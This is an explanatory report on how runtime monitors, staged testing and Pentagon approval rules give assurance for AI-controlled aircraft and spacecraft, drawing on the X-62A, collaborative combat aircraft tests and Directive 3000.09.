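In the basic design, called the Simplex architecture, the unverified controller normally flies the aircraft while a monitor checks the aircraft's state and the controller's commands. When the aircraft is about to break a limit, a switch hands control to a backup that performs a simple manoeuvre, such as levelling the wings and climbing. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain that the monitor works the same way for any controller, including a person or a neural network.

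The monitor has to act well before the aircraft reaches the limit, while the backup can still save it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything but can no longer stop in time. For a simple system, engineers can work out in advance which states the backup can recover from and write them as a formula. For a more complicated one, the monitor can repeatedly simulate the backup manoeuvre during the flight, each time from the current state, and check that it ends safely. The further ahead it simulates, the more an error in the sensors or the model matters.

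Which ending is safe depends on the vehicle. A hovering drone can stop, while a fixed-wing aircraft can fly in circles and a spacecraft can enter a collision-free orbit.

Designers also have to decide when the unverified controller gets control back. If the switch returns control as soon as the danger passes, it may flip rapidly between the two controllers and wear out the actuators. Designers can instead keep the backup in control until something further happens, such as a person resetting the system.

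### How far above the floor must the backup take over?

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 50 metres per second towards a minimum permitted height. Switching to the backup controller takes 0.5 seconds, during which the aircraft drops 25 metres. The backup then slows the descent at 20 m/s², so stopping it takes another 62.5 metres (the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, or 2,500/40). The switch must therefore start at least 87.5 metres above the minimum height. If the altimeter can read 10 metres too high, the margin must be 97.5 metres.

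At twice the sink rate, the aircraft needs 300 metres, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

The calculation also assumes that the aircraft sinks steadily until the backup takes over. An unverified controller might push the nose down during that half-second. If it adds 10 m/s² of downward acceleration, the aircraft needs about 102 metres of height instead of 87.5. Engineers who can't predict the controller have to plan for the worst command it could give in that time, but a larger margin leaves the controller less airspace to use, even when it is behaving well.

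### The ASTM standard

ASTM International, a standards body, based its F3269 standard for uncrewed aircraft on the Simplex design. Under F3269, an aircraft can have several backups, such as one for avoiding the ground and another for staying out of closed airspace. If the aircraft is about to break two limits at once, the switch has to select one of the backups. One design that Hobbs and colleagues describe deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would. The aircraft might then enter closed airspace while climbing away from the ground.

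*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) explains that the monitor, switch and backup need a higher level of assurance than the controller they protect against, and that the monitor needs inputs it can trust. If this protection is no easier to verify than the controller, engineers gain little by adding it.

### Adjusting a command with a control barrier function

Switching to a backup takes all control away from the main controller. A newer design uses a filter that leaves the main controller in charge and changes its commands as little as possible. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the second edition of the F3269 standard allowed for such filters.

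Many filters use a control barrier function, written h(x), where x is the aircraft's state. The function is positive when the aircraft can still stay within its limits and zero at the edge of that region. A command u is acceptable only if:

Lf h(x) + Lg h(x) u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The first two terms, Lf h(x) and Lg h(x) u, add up to the rate at which h changes, and only the second depends on the command. The last term, α(h(x)), is zero at the edge and grows with h, so the aircraft can lose margin quickly when it has plenty but can't lose any at the edge. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that selects the acceptable command closest to the one the controller gave.

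For the sinking aircraft, h can be the height above the floor minus the braking distance, ignoring the switching delay. A steady descent at 50 metres per second reduces h by 50 metres every second. Each 1 m/s² of upward acceleration offsets 2.5 metres per second of that loss, because it shortens the braking distance. If α(h) is numerically equal to h, the condition becomes −50 + 2.5u + h ≥ 0, where u is the upward acceleration.

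| Height above the floor, still sinking at 50 m/s | Margin h | Lowest upward acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 87.5 m | −15 m/s², so the controller can still steepen the descent |
| 112.5 m | 50 m | 0, so it can continue the descent but not steepen it |
| 87.5 m | 25 m | 10 m/s² |
| 62.5 m | 0 m | 20 m/s², the full backup manoeuvre |

An instant switch would not act until 62.5 metres and would then apply the full 20 m/s². The filter starts to slow a steady descent earlier, at 112.5 metres, and does so more gently.

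Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report what they believe is the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. They flew their system, Guardrails, on the X-62A in September 2024. It doesn't solve the inequality. Instead, it blends the pilot's command with a backup command for a level 180-degree turn:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

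The weight λ is e^(−βh) while h is positive. Here h is the smallest margin the system predicts during the backup manoeuvre, and β is a constant the designers choose. λ is close to 0 far from a limit, where the pilot has almost full control, and rises to 1 at the limit.

Guardrails supervised a human pilot rather than an AI. Over five flights and 14 test points, the pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. Singletary and colleagues report a 100 per cent success rate. The aircraft stayed above its altitude floor and out of the closed airspace, but it exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g because its actuators were more complicated than modelled. It also bobbed when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, and Guardrails intervened relatively far from the floor.

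The mathematical guarantee applies to a model that treats the aircraft as a single point flying in still air. The tests suggest the model was good enough for these limits. Singletary also runs a company that develops this kind of safety technology, so an independent repeat of the tests would be useful.

### Machine-learned agents in a modified F-16

The Air Force Test Pilot School had used the two-seat X-62A, or VISTA, for more than two decades before AI agents flew the aircraft. It can imitate the handling of other aircraft, so it is useful for testing new flight controls. In *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, describes the first flights under its Air Combat Evolution programme, which took place in early December 2022. Four teams flew different agents against simulated opponents, with simulated weapons.

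The programme made 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in that time. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the agents flew defensive manoeuvres first and later fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

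The engineers could modify the agents so freely because they did not change the aircraft's "safety trips". The Air Current reports that this system, proven in the late 1990s, monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The limits are tighter than those of an ordinary F-16, which leaves the pilot room to recover. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said every test was "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

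Defense News (2024) reports that two pilots were on board to monitor the systems and switch between agents, and that they never had to take over. Kohler says only that the test pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights, which does not rule out an automatic trip ending any of the other tests.

The X-62A flights support the conclusion that an AI can fly a fighter safely inside more than 200 monitored limits with pilots ready to take over. This is narrower than Kohler's conclusion that the X-62A proved non-deterministic AI can be safe in aerospace. By the 3/r rule, 21 flights without a takeover are too few to rule out that pilots would need to take over on one flight in seven, and that figure assumes the software never changed.

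AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* notes that the Air Force didn't disclose who won, so the flights revealed little about how well the agents fight. The flights also didn't test a backup for an uncrewed jet. After a safety trip, a trained pilot can fly the X-62A home, but an uncrewed jet would need an automatic system to do this.

James Valpiani, then the school's commandant, made a more modest claim in *The AI Test Force*, telling Prince that the aircraft lets engineers test immature software that may perform poorly, without really putting the aircraft or its crew at risk.

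The X-62A has flown more demanding tests since then:

- In missile-evasion tests announced in February 2026, the agents completed more than 100 test points. Engineers corrected the code and loaded it into the aircraft within hours, The Aviationist (2026) reports.
- In tests in April 2026, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 training jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) counts 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights and presents the tests as a step beyond simulated target data. The count is hard to judge without the number of attempts.
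- Also in April, the school tried out extra safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits chosen by their users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

DARPA and the Air Force have also extended this work beyond the X-62A. *AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA* (Taylor, 2026) reports that an F-16 fitted with an autonomy kit began flying under AI control in July 2026. The kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged, and a pilot on board can switch between human and AI control. The X-62A's long record of safety trips applies only to that aircraft, so the converted F-16s need separate evidence for their own protections.

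### When the spacecraft is safe but the mission fails

A monitor can keep a vehicle within its limits without detecting that the vehicle has stopped doing its job. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines guardrails, its general term for runtime assurance, with watchdogs. Guardrails intervene to keep the spacecraft within its limits, while watchdogs predict when the AI will perform badly and raise an alert.

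A guardrail can also protect the mission if its backup can complete the task. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery guardrails, which only prevent a particular violation, from reversionary guardrails, which switch to a simpler controller that can continue the mission. A satellite that goes into safe mode points its solar panels at the Sun and waits for instructions, so it survives but its mission stops.

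Researchers tested a watchdog called BetterNet on data from a small satellite. A neural network chose where the satellite should point, and had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. The researchers had used simulations to learn how the values in the network's inner layers related to its performance. BetterNet used that relationship to estimate the chance that the network would meet both requirements. It also measured how far the current situation differed from the simulated ones.

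As the Sun approached the target direction, the network turned the sensor away to protect it. The sensor moved more than 30 degrees away from the target at about 1,250 seconds. BetterNet's prediction had started to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes earlier.

The warning would have given operators time to make other plans, but a simpler check might have worked as well. When the Sun is less than 15 degrees from the target, no direction can meet both requirements. Operators could have predicted the failure from the Sun's known path if it came that close during the test. One example can't show how often BetterNet would raise false alarms. Hobbs and colleagues leave the performance of their guardrails to future work, so the case study supports the watchdog more than the combination.

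### Where the protection runs out

A monitor protects only against hazards its designers thought of. During some Guardrails tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly. Guardrails didn't control airspeed, and Singletary and colleagues suggest limiting the pitch angle and angle of attack, which would address this hazard now that it is known. Hazard analysis can reveal some other hazards before a flight. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues used System-Theoretic Process Analysis to look for them in a planned test of a neural network flying in formation.

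A correct monitor can still fail if its sensor data is wrong. If the altimeter in the earlier example reads 100 metres too high, the backup won't take over until the aircraft is 12.5 metres below the floor. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues recommend checking for missing signals and values outside a reasonable range, but these checks may not catch a wrong value that is plausible. When they do find a fault, the system may have to shut itself off and leave the aircraft unprotected, because a recovery based on the wrong attitude could fly the aircraft into the ground.

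Some situations have no safe backup. An aircraft short of fuel can't circle for long, and a jet circling over a battlefield may be an easy target. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) raises a related objection, that F3269 covers a single drone and provides no way to tell the rest of a swarm why that drone has ended its flight or started to circle. It proposes sending information about the drone's health to the others so that they can replan. This requires extra hardware, which makes it suitable only for drones heavier than 10 kilograms.

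Widening the margin to cover larger errors also causes more needless interventions, which is why Auto GCAS had a nuisance budget. The Guardrails designers could have reduced the bobbing by taking more control from the pilot near the limit, but they chose to let the pilot keep it. Needless interventions can't annoy a learned controller, but they may still make it miss its target.

### What can a certifier set aside?

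With runtime assurance, a certifier doesn't have to establish that a learned controller will never command a dangerous manoeuvre. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues say that engineers no longer need to design the controller to traditional safety standards or repeat the safety verification each time they change it, but that some confidence in the controller is still necessary.

Testing the protection takes far less flying than testing the whole aircraft. Suppose a learned controller heads for the altitude floor once in 100 flight hours, and the protection fails on one such occasion in 10,000. The aircraft then goes below the floor once in a million flight hours. To support the one-in-10,000 failure rate, testers need about 30,000 independent challenges to the protection without a failure, and they could run most of them in a validated simulator. Testing the whole aircraft would take about three million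 flight hours.

Suppose the protection fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed. If an update makes the controller head for the altitude floor once an hour, the aircraft will go below it on average once in 10,000 hours, even though the protection is unchanged. The new controller might also dive more steeply than any dive in the test. The certifier therefore needs evidence of how often, and in what ways, each version of the controller will rely on the protection.

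The certifier also has to examine everything that the protection depends on, including its sensors and the actuators that carry out the backup manoeuvre. For example, the monitor and the neural network might both get the positions of other aircraft from the same image-processing software. If that software misses an aircraft, the network may steer towards it and the monitor won't intervene. The software therefore has to meet the same standard as the monitor, even if it also relies on machine learning. If it can't, the engineers have to give the monitor another source, such as radar.

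## How do test programmes build confidence in stages?

Test programmes for autonomous aircraft usually begin in simulation and give the software more control as it passes each stage. If something goes wrong, engineers can return to an earlier stage, ideally before anyone is hurt. The US Air Force is testing its collaborative combat aircraft this way, moving from first flights in August 2025 to missile firings in July and November 2026. But passing a stage is evidence of safety only if an unsafe aircraft would probably have failed it.

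### Five stages, each with a way back

The table shows how a staged release might work for an invented uncrewed jet that has to keep formation with a crewed fighter.

| Stage | What happens | Example of an exit criterion | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The software flies a computer model of the jet | No collisions in 30,000 varied encounters | Correct the software and rerun the encounters |
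| Hardware in the loop | The real flight computer runs the software, while a simulator supplies the sensor signals | The computer responds in time, even when a signal is missing or wrong | Return to simulation |
| Shadow running | The software receives live data on a real flight, but its commands go only to a log | Reviewers find no unsafe command in 3,000 varied decisions | Stop logging, which doesn't affect the flight |
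| Supervised flight | The software flies the jet, and a person can take over | 300 hours in which nobody has to take over for safety | The supervisor takes over, and engineers restore the previous software |
| Wider authority | The software needs fewer approvals, or gets new tasks or worse weather | Failures stay below an agreed rate for each new task | Restore the approvals or the old limits |

By the 3/r rule, the simulated encounters support a collision rate below one in 10,000, but only in the simulator. The supervised flights are real flights, but they support only the claim that a supervisor has to take over less than once in 100 hours. The later stages are too short to prove much by themselves, so each stage has to check the assumptions behind the earlier ones.

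Shadow running also doesn't test the consequences of the software's decisions, because the pilot controls the aircraft. If the software would have turned left and the pilot turns right, all its later inputs follow from the right turn. An error that would have grown over ten minutes under the software's control therefore doesn't develop during the test.

### From first flight to mission software

General Atomics' YFQ-42A began flight tests in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October, according to Stassis (2026), in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*. A first flight shows that the airframe, engine and flight controls work together in planned conditions, but it provides little evidence that the aircraft can perform its mission.

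Collaborative combat aircraft need flight control software to keep them stable and on course, and mission autonomy software to work out how to carry out a task. A government standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, defines how the two exchange data. In *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*, Taylor relays General Atomics' account of a YFQ-42A flight that used mission software from another company, Collins Aerospace. Someone at a ground console switched the software on, and an operator sent it mission-level commands for more than four hours.

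The flight showed that one company's software can direct another company's aircraft. Separating mission software from flight control should also reduce testing, because testers can keep their evidence about flight control when the mission software changes, provided the new version doesn't demand manoeuvres that the old one never did. The X-62A's fixed safety trips similarly let engineers keep changing its AI agents. But a standard for exchanging data doesn't ensure that the data is correct, and the YFQ-42A that crashed in April 2026 had miscalculated its own weight and balance. The company's account also leaves out how often the operator had to correct the mission software.

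### Two missiles and no real target

The Air Force worked up to the YFQ-44A's first missile firing in steps. DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), an official release, says that the aircraft first carried inert weapons so that engineers could check its handling. Testers then used a simulated environment to check that it carried out operators' weapon commands precisely. In July 2026 the Air Force announced that the jet had fired an inert AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert.

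The YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 from an internal bay in November, according to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*. Stassis (2026) reports in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that this target was digital too.

The firings showed that the missile could launch from each aircraft and that the chain of commands worked. They left open whether a formation of jets and crewed fighters can find, identify and track a real aircraft that is trying to evade them.

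Anduril called its 2026 test an "end-to-end" strike, but the phrase covered much more when an Air Force test manager used it in 2022 for the first missile shot by the F-15EX, a crewed fighter. According to Defense News' *Eagle II gets its claws* (2022), the fighter found a real target drone with its own sensors, tracked it and fired. The Air Force ended the missile's flight early once it judged the test a success.

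The comparison is slightly unfair, because the first collaborative combat aircraft are mainly weapons carriers and may rely on other aircraft to find targets. They still need an accurate position for the target. An aircraft flying at 300 metres per second moves 600 metres in two seconds. Testers therefore have to find out how old or wrong a shared position can be before the shot fails, and a digital target has only the errors that somebody programmed.

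The DVIDS release says that a human operator always decides whether to fire, but it also quotes General Dale White, who manages the Pentagon's critical weapon programmes, as saying that the jets can carry out the firing sequence autonomously within limits a pilot sets. These statements can both be true if a person authorises the shot and the jet then carries out the sequence. In that case, testers should also check what the jet does if the operator changes her mind or the radio link fails after she gives the order, but the release mentions no such test.

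### From one cockpit to a large exercise

*F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reports that a YFQ-44A took tactical direction from an F-22 fighter in flight in October 2026. The test moved control from the ground into a cockpit, but it didn't show whether a pilot can direct several of these jets while in combat herself. The Air Force had come closer to testing this with a different drone, the XQ-58A. Airforce Technology's *USAF F-16, F-15 pilots in human-machine teaming demo* describes two fighter pilots controlling two drones each in a simulated combat scenario.

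Other exercises tested whether the Air Force could keep the aircraft running. At Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, airmen serviced, refuelled and relaunched YFQ-44As and loaded them with inert missiles, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). The jets also flew alongside crewed aircraft in simulated scenarios. In June and July, Boeing's MQ-28 flew with US and coalition aircraft in the Valiant Shield exercise. Boeing told AVweb that this gave the Air Force data on deployment and upkeep (*Boeing MQ-28 Flies With U.S. Air Force In Indo-Pacific Exercise*). Because the MQ-28 is a different aircraft, the exercise is better evidence of how to operate such jets than of whether the other two are safe.

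In September, an officer in the unit that develops operating methods for the jets said they had not yet taken part in a real large-force exercise. UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to first large-scale exercise in Florida*, which quotes him, reports that two jets of each type have since flown to Florida for such an exercise, Emerald Flag, in December 2026. La Opinión's *Estados Unidos pondrá a prueba sus drones de combate autónomos* (2026) says the exercise will include the jets' first live attempt at a complete attack, from finding a threat to engaging it with human authorisation. Some or all of the threats may be simulated.

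It isn't clear whether the four jets taking part are prototypes or production aircraft. Defense Daily's *USAF Plans Participation of Early CCA Production Aircraft In Emerald Flag* reported a plan to send early production aircraft, but UA.News refers to the four by their prototype names. If they are prototypes, testers will still have to check that the production jets behave the same way.

### Kendall's case for simulators and exercises

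Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force under President Biden, argues that operators will come to trust uncrewed jets by using them in simulators and exercises. "You have to accumulate a basis for trust over time," he said at a roundtable in July 2026, Military Times reports. He thinks simulators with people in the cockpits are the best tool for learning to use the jets, because crews can fight far more battles in a simulator. In those simulated battles, he said, the side with the uncrewed jets was winning easily and losing no crewed fighters. He once asked a crew developing tactics why there wasn't more resistance to the aircraft, and a young pilot answered that the aircraft would save their lives.

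Simulators can teach pilots when to rely on the jet, but only if the simulated jet fails in the same ways as the real one. If it always responds correctly to commands, pilots will learn to trust the real jet too much. The simulated victories also depend on the programmers' assumptions about the enemy, and they are better evidence that a reliable jet would be useful than that this jet is reliable. Kendall was in office while the programme took shape, so he has some stake in its success.

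He worries that the Air Force will treat early setbacks in exercises as an excuse to "retreat". It retreated in 2003, when it restricted Patriot crews after the shootdowns. But a staged release allows for going back a stage, and doing so needn't end the programme. The YFQ-42A, for example, returned to flight after its crash.

Kendall's worry is a good reason for the Air Force to decide before an exercise begins which failures would ground the jet, which would only restrict a task, and which would go on a list of things to fix. Otherwise enthusiasts can explain away any failure and sceptics can use it to stop the programme.

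### An AI agent that reached orbit without passing its checks

*Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Whitney and Melville, 2025) sets out six phases for giving an AI agent control of a small satellite. The agent learned by trial and error in simulation, with rewards for keeping the satellite working. It could let the satellite drift, turn the solar panels towards the Sun, or slow the reaction wheels, which spin to turn the satellite.

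1. Train and test the agent on a digital twin, a simulation of that particular satellite.
2. Examine its decisions until operators understand them.
3. Test its connections on a copy of the hardware on the ground.
4. Test them on the satellite itself.
5. Let the agent recommend actions, with a person approving each one.
6. Let it act alone, using types of action that people have approved in advance.

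Whitney and Melville carried out the first four phases. In orbit the agent ran in shadow mode and could not command the satellite.

In phase 2, the researchers varied the battery charge and wheel speed and observed the agent's choices. An agent with a nearly empty battery should turn towards the Sun, but its choices looked random even in obvious cases. After they retrained it in a harder simulation, with a smaller battery and lower wheel-speed limits, it drifted almost regardless of the satellite's condition. The paper reports "improved responsiveness" in its conclusion, although its results section states that the agent "remains unresponsive".

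More problems appeared after launch. The software put some telemetry in the wrong columns, so the agent received wheel speeds in place of other values. Some units differed from those in the simulation. The digital twin was also inaccurate because it slowed the wheels with thrusters, while the real satellite used magnetic devices.

None of this endangered the satellite, which is a strong argument for shadow running. Flying an agent that had failed its checks was also reasonable, since it had no authority and the flight exposed faults that ground tests had missed. But anyone who heard only that the project had completed four of its six phases would think the agent was much better than it was. Whitney and Melville intend to repeat the early phases until the agent passes, and a strict rule requiring this would belong before phase 5.

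### How many successes before a robot works alone on the Moon?

*A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* (Dickinson, Grouchy and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on exit criteria. After ground tests, people on Earth operate the robot while the autonomous software monitors and makes suggestions. The software then takes over under human supervision, and finally works alone with occasional checks. People with something to lose, such as the owners of nearby equipment, agree the exit criteria for each phase in advance. If the surroundings or the algorithm change, the robot must requalify for the affected tasks.

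The method draws on earlier space missions such as Orbital Express, in which two satellites practised docking and repair in 2007. At first the satellites waited for approval from the ground between commands. Controllers gradually removed these pauses, and about four months after launch the satellites completed a whole rendezvous and servicing operation without stopping for approval.

More approvals don't always improve supervision, though. On the International Space Station, software for the robotic arms prompted operators for permission so often that they risked becoming complacent. On NASA's Curiosity rover, engineers instead let the software choose targets for a laser that can vaporise rock, but kept the existing checks against the laser hitting the rover and added new ones.

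Dickinson and colleagues base the number of trials for each task on the risk and the confidence required. In their planned demonstration, a robotic arm on a stationary lander will generally attempt each task at least ten times per phase. Ten successes in a row would give 95 per cent confidence only that the arm fails less than about 26 per cent of the time. They also mention a possible target of 99.7 per cent success, which would take about 1,000 successes in a row to demonstrate with the same confidence.

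Ten trials may still be enough for this mission, because the arm can't reach astronauts or anyone else's equipment and will have finished its main job before it starts working alone. The owner of a lunar habitat should ask for many more trials before letting the same arm work nearby.

### What the Government Accountability Office found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined how the Pentagon tests weapons. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compares test policies with four practices that it recommends:

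- involving testers early
- testing in repeated cycles as the design develops
- using digital twins and digital threads, which link a system's data throughout its life
- asking users for feedback throughout

Policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices, but policies for major programmes and the faster "middle tier" route, which together account for most weapons spending, largely did not. GAO also reviewed eight programmes and found no evidence that they had used the practices. In nearly half, officials had not asked testers for advice on the acquisition strategy. Testers need to examine a contractor's models to judge how much a successful simulation shows, but Air Force testers said that getting the models and data had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation.

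GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one, because the Navy said its policy already involved users enough.

GAO's main concern was speed. Major programmes now expect to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first capability, and GAO thinks repeated testing would expose problems sooner. That could also make weapons safer, since engineers can fix faults before building much around them. But GAO didn't measure safety, and its goal for each cycle is a "minimum viable product", a first version useful enough to field, which could still be unsafe. Faster cycles also need quick ways to retest whatever each change might have affected.

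### When is passing a stage evidence of safety?

The Air Force awarded production contracts for both jets in June 2026, before it announced any missile firing and before the F-22 and Emerald Flag tests. Those tests can't have been conditions for the contracts, but they could still decide when squadrons may use the jets and for what. Ordering early saves time if faults found later are in software. But acting on a bad result becomes harder as the Air Force pays for more aircraft.

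A single success is also weak evidence. A jet that mishandled one missile release in 20 would still pass a one-shot test 95 per cent of the time. Testers would need 59 releases without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 20, and they are unlikely to fire that many missiles for one test.

Engineers can learn more from a few shots if they first predict the missile's path and the timing of each command. The test stage would be complete once the measurements fell within limits written down before the flight. Testers would then have more reason to rely on the simulator for other releases in similar conditions. White said the July firing let the programme check its digital models against actual data, which is the right use of the firing. An outsider would need to see the predictions and the errors to judge the result.

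The criterion should also limit the number of attempts. Suppose an unsafe jet has a 20 per cent chance of passing a test. If its makers can try five times and report only the best result, its chance of passing at least once rises to 67 per cent. The makers should be free to fix a fault and try again, but the record should include the failures, and they should test the corrected jet in some conditions that its engineers haven't seen.

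A demanding test of a complete attack would use real aircraft that don't follow a script known to the jet's operators. Some should be friendly, and some should have a broken identification signal, as the Tornado did in 2003. Testers could delay the shared target position, jam the radio link after the order to fire, and count every time the jet released a weapon when it shouldn't have. A jet that passed only with a clear radio link might still be fit for missions without jamming. The Air Force could approve it for those missions and require a person to approve every shot until it had passed the remaining tests.

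## Who in defence accepts the risk, and on what evidence?

In the United States, three senior Pentagon officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must do so again before troops use it. Many armed drones do not go through this review because a person selects their targets. In Britain, a named commander accepts the risk that a military aircraft might accidentally kill someone, and is accountable for that risk while the aircraft flies under their command. The American officials mainly check that people will keep enough control over the use of force, while the British commander relies on a safety case.

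### Which weapons need senior approval?

The US rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. This includes weapons that an operator is watching and can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although it may find and track them and time the shot itself.

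The operator can select a group of targets, but it has to be a particular group, such as one flight of enemy aircraft, rather than any aircraft of a given model. A pilot who tells her uncrewed jet to shoot down the two fighters ahead is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon. If she tells the same jet, with the same missile, to shoot down any fighter of that model within 50 kilometres, she is using an autonomous one.

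The Air Force says a human always decides whether its collaborative combat aircraft fire. By that description, the jets are semi-autonomous and don't need senior review and approval. But General White has said they can carry out the firing sequence within limits a pilot sets. Whether that is still semi-autonomous depends on whether the limits name particular aircraft or only an area and a type of target. If the jets are meant to choose their own targets in even one mode, they need the review.

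Three kinds of autonomous weapon are exempt from it:

- weapons that defend a base, or a vehicle or ship with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target equipment
- weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, under the same two conditions
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a microwave beam that stops an engine

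A new weapon like Patriot that fires automatically at missiles aimed at a base would presumably qualify for the first exemption. The exemption is reasonable because a crew under missile attack may have only seconds to act. But it depends on what people intend the weapon to hit. Patriot's automatic mode was intended for missiles, but in 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

The service that owns a weapon makes the first judgment on whether it is exempt. Pentagon guidance must require a written record of that decision before development and again before fielding. A working group of officials will advise the service if asked. A commander who wants to use an exempt weapon in a way that isn't exempt needs approval first.

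The directive doesn't apply to unarmed aircraft, mines or cyber weapons. Airworthiness authorities are responsible for the risk that an unarmed autonomous drone might fall on a town.

### Two approvals

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both approvals. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the approval before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the one before fielding. The table lists the main things they must verify.

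| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its displays and the crew's training allow this |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Protections are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes in the surroundings, the data and the use |
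| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance, and engineers have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The first approval rests mostly on designs and plans. Formal development starts at a set milestone for major programmes and after the preliminary design review for others, so a service can experiment before then without seeking approval. Fielding means any operational use, however the service acquired the weapon, so a prototype used in operations also needs the second approval.

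"Appropriate" human judgment is a loose standard. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of judgment varies between weapons and situations. The standard doesn't require anyone to control the weapon by hand. A commander might satisfy it by deciding where, when and why to release a weapon that then finds its own targets, so it matters how large an area the weapon searches and for how long.

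Officials must review a weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval. The directive sets no threshold for a substantial change. A service that retrains its target-recognition network every month has a reason to call each change minor, and three senior Pentagon officials can't review a weapon every month. It would help if the first approval stated which changes the service may make without another review.

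Michael Horowitz, who directed the policy office responsible for the directive, told Breaking Defense (2023) and other reporters that the 2023 revision was "not a major policy change" and that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. The revision expanded the text from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and the working group. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the revision imposed no major new limits.

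### Testing without a pass mark

The directive still requires exempt and semi-autonomous weapons to go through verification and validation, followed by realistic developmental and operational tests against enemies who adapt. Testers also have to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior".

After the first operational tests, engineers have to check that later changes haven't weakened critical safety features. The directive treats a weapon as moving between operating states. For example, an uncrewed jet might search, track a target, wait for permission and then fire. If an update let it go straight from tracking to firing, each state might work as before, but the jet would no longer wait for permission. The Pentagon's director of operational testing can require a new test of the whole weapon after a change like that.

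The directive sets no maximum failure rate or minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, though it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on such thresholds. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. Some such qualification is necessary, because a weapon that never fired would avoid all unintended engagements but be useless. But it leaves the officials to decide what is acceptable. If they accepted one unintended engagement in 1,000, the 3/r rule would require 3,000 realistic engagements without an unintended one, most of which would have to be simulated.

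DoD Manual 5000.101 gives testers more detail on operational testing, and the 2025 guidebook does the same for developmental testing. Other guidance overlaps with them, including an instruction described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction, which took effect in September 2026, requires developers to treat code written by AI as unverified and requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. It covers software generally and doesn't replace tests of the whole weapon.

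Written rules don't ensure that project teams follow them. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements didn't align with the department's six tenets for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The division that helps teach staff about the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

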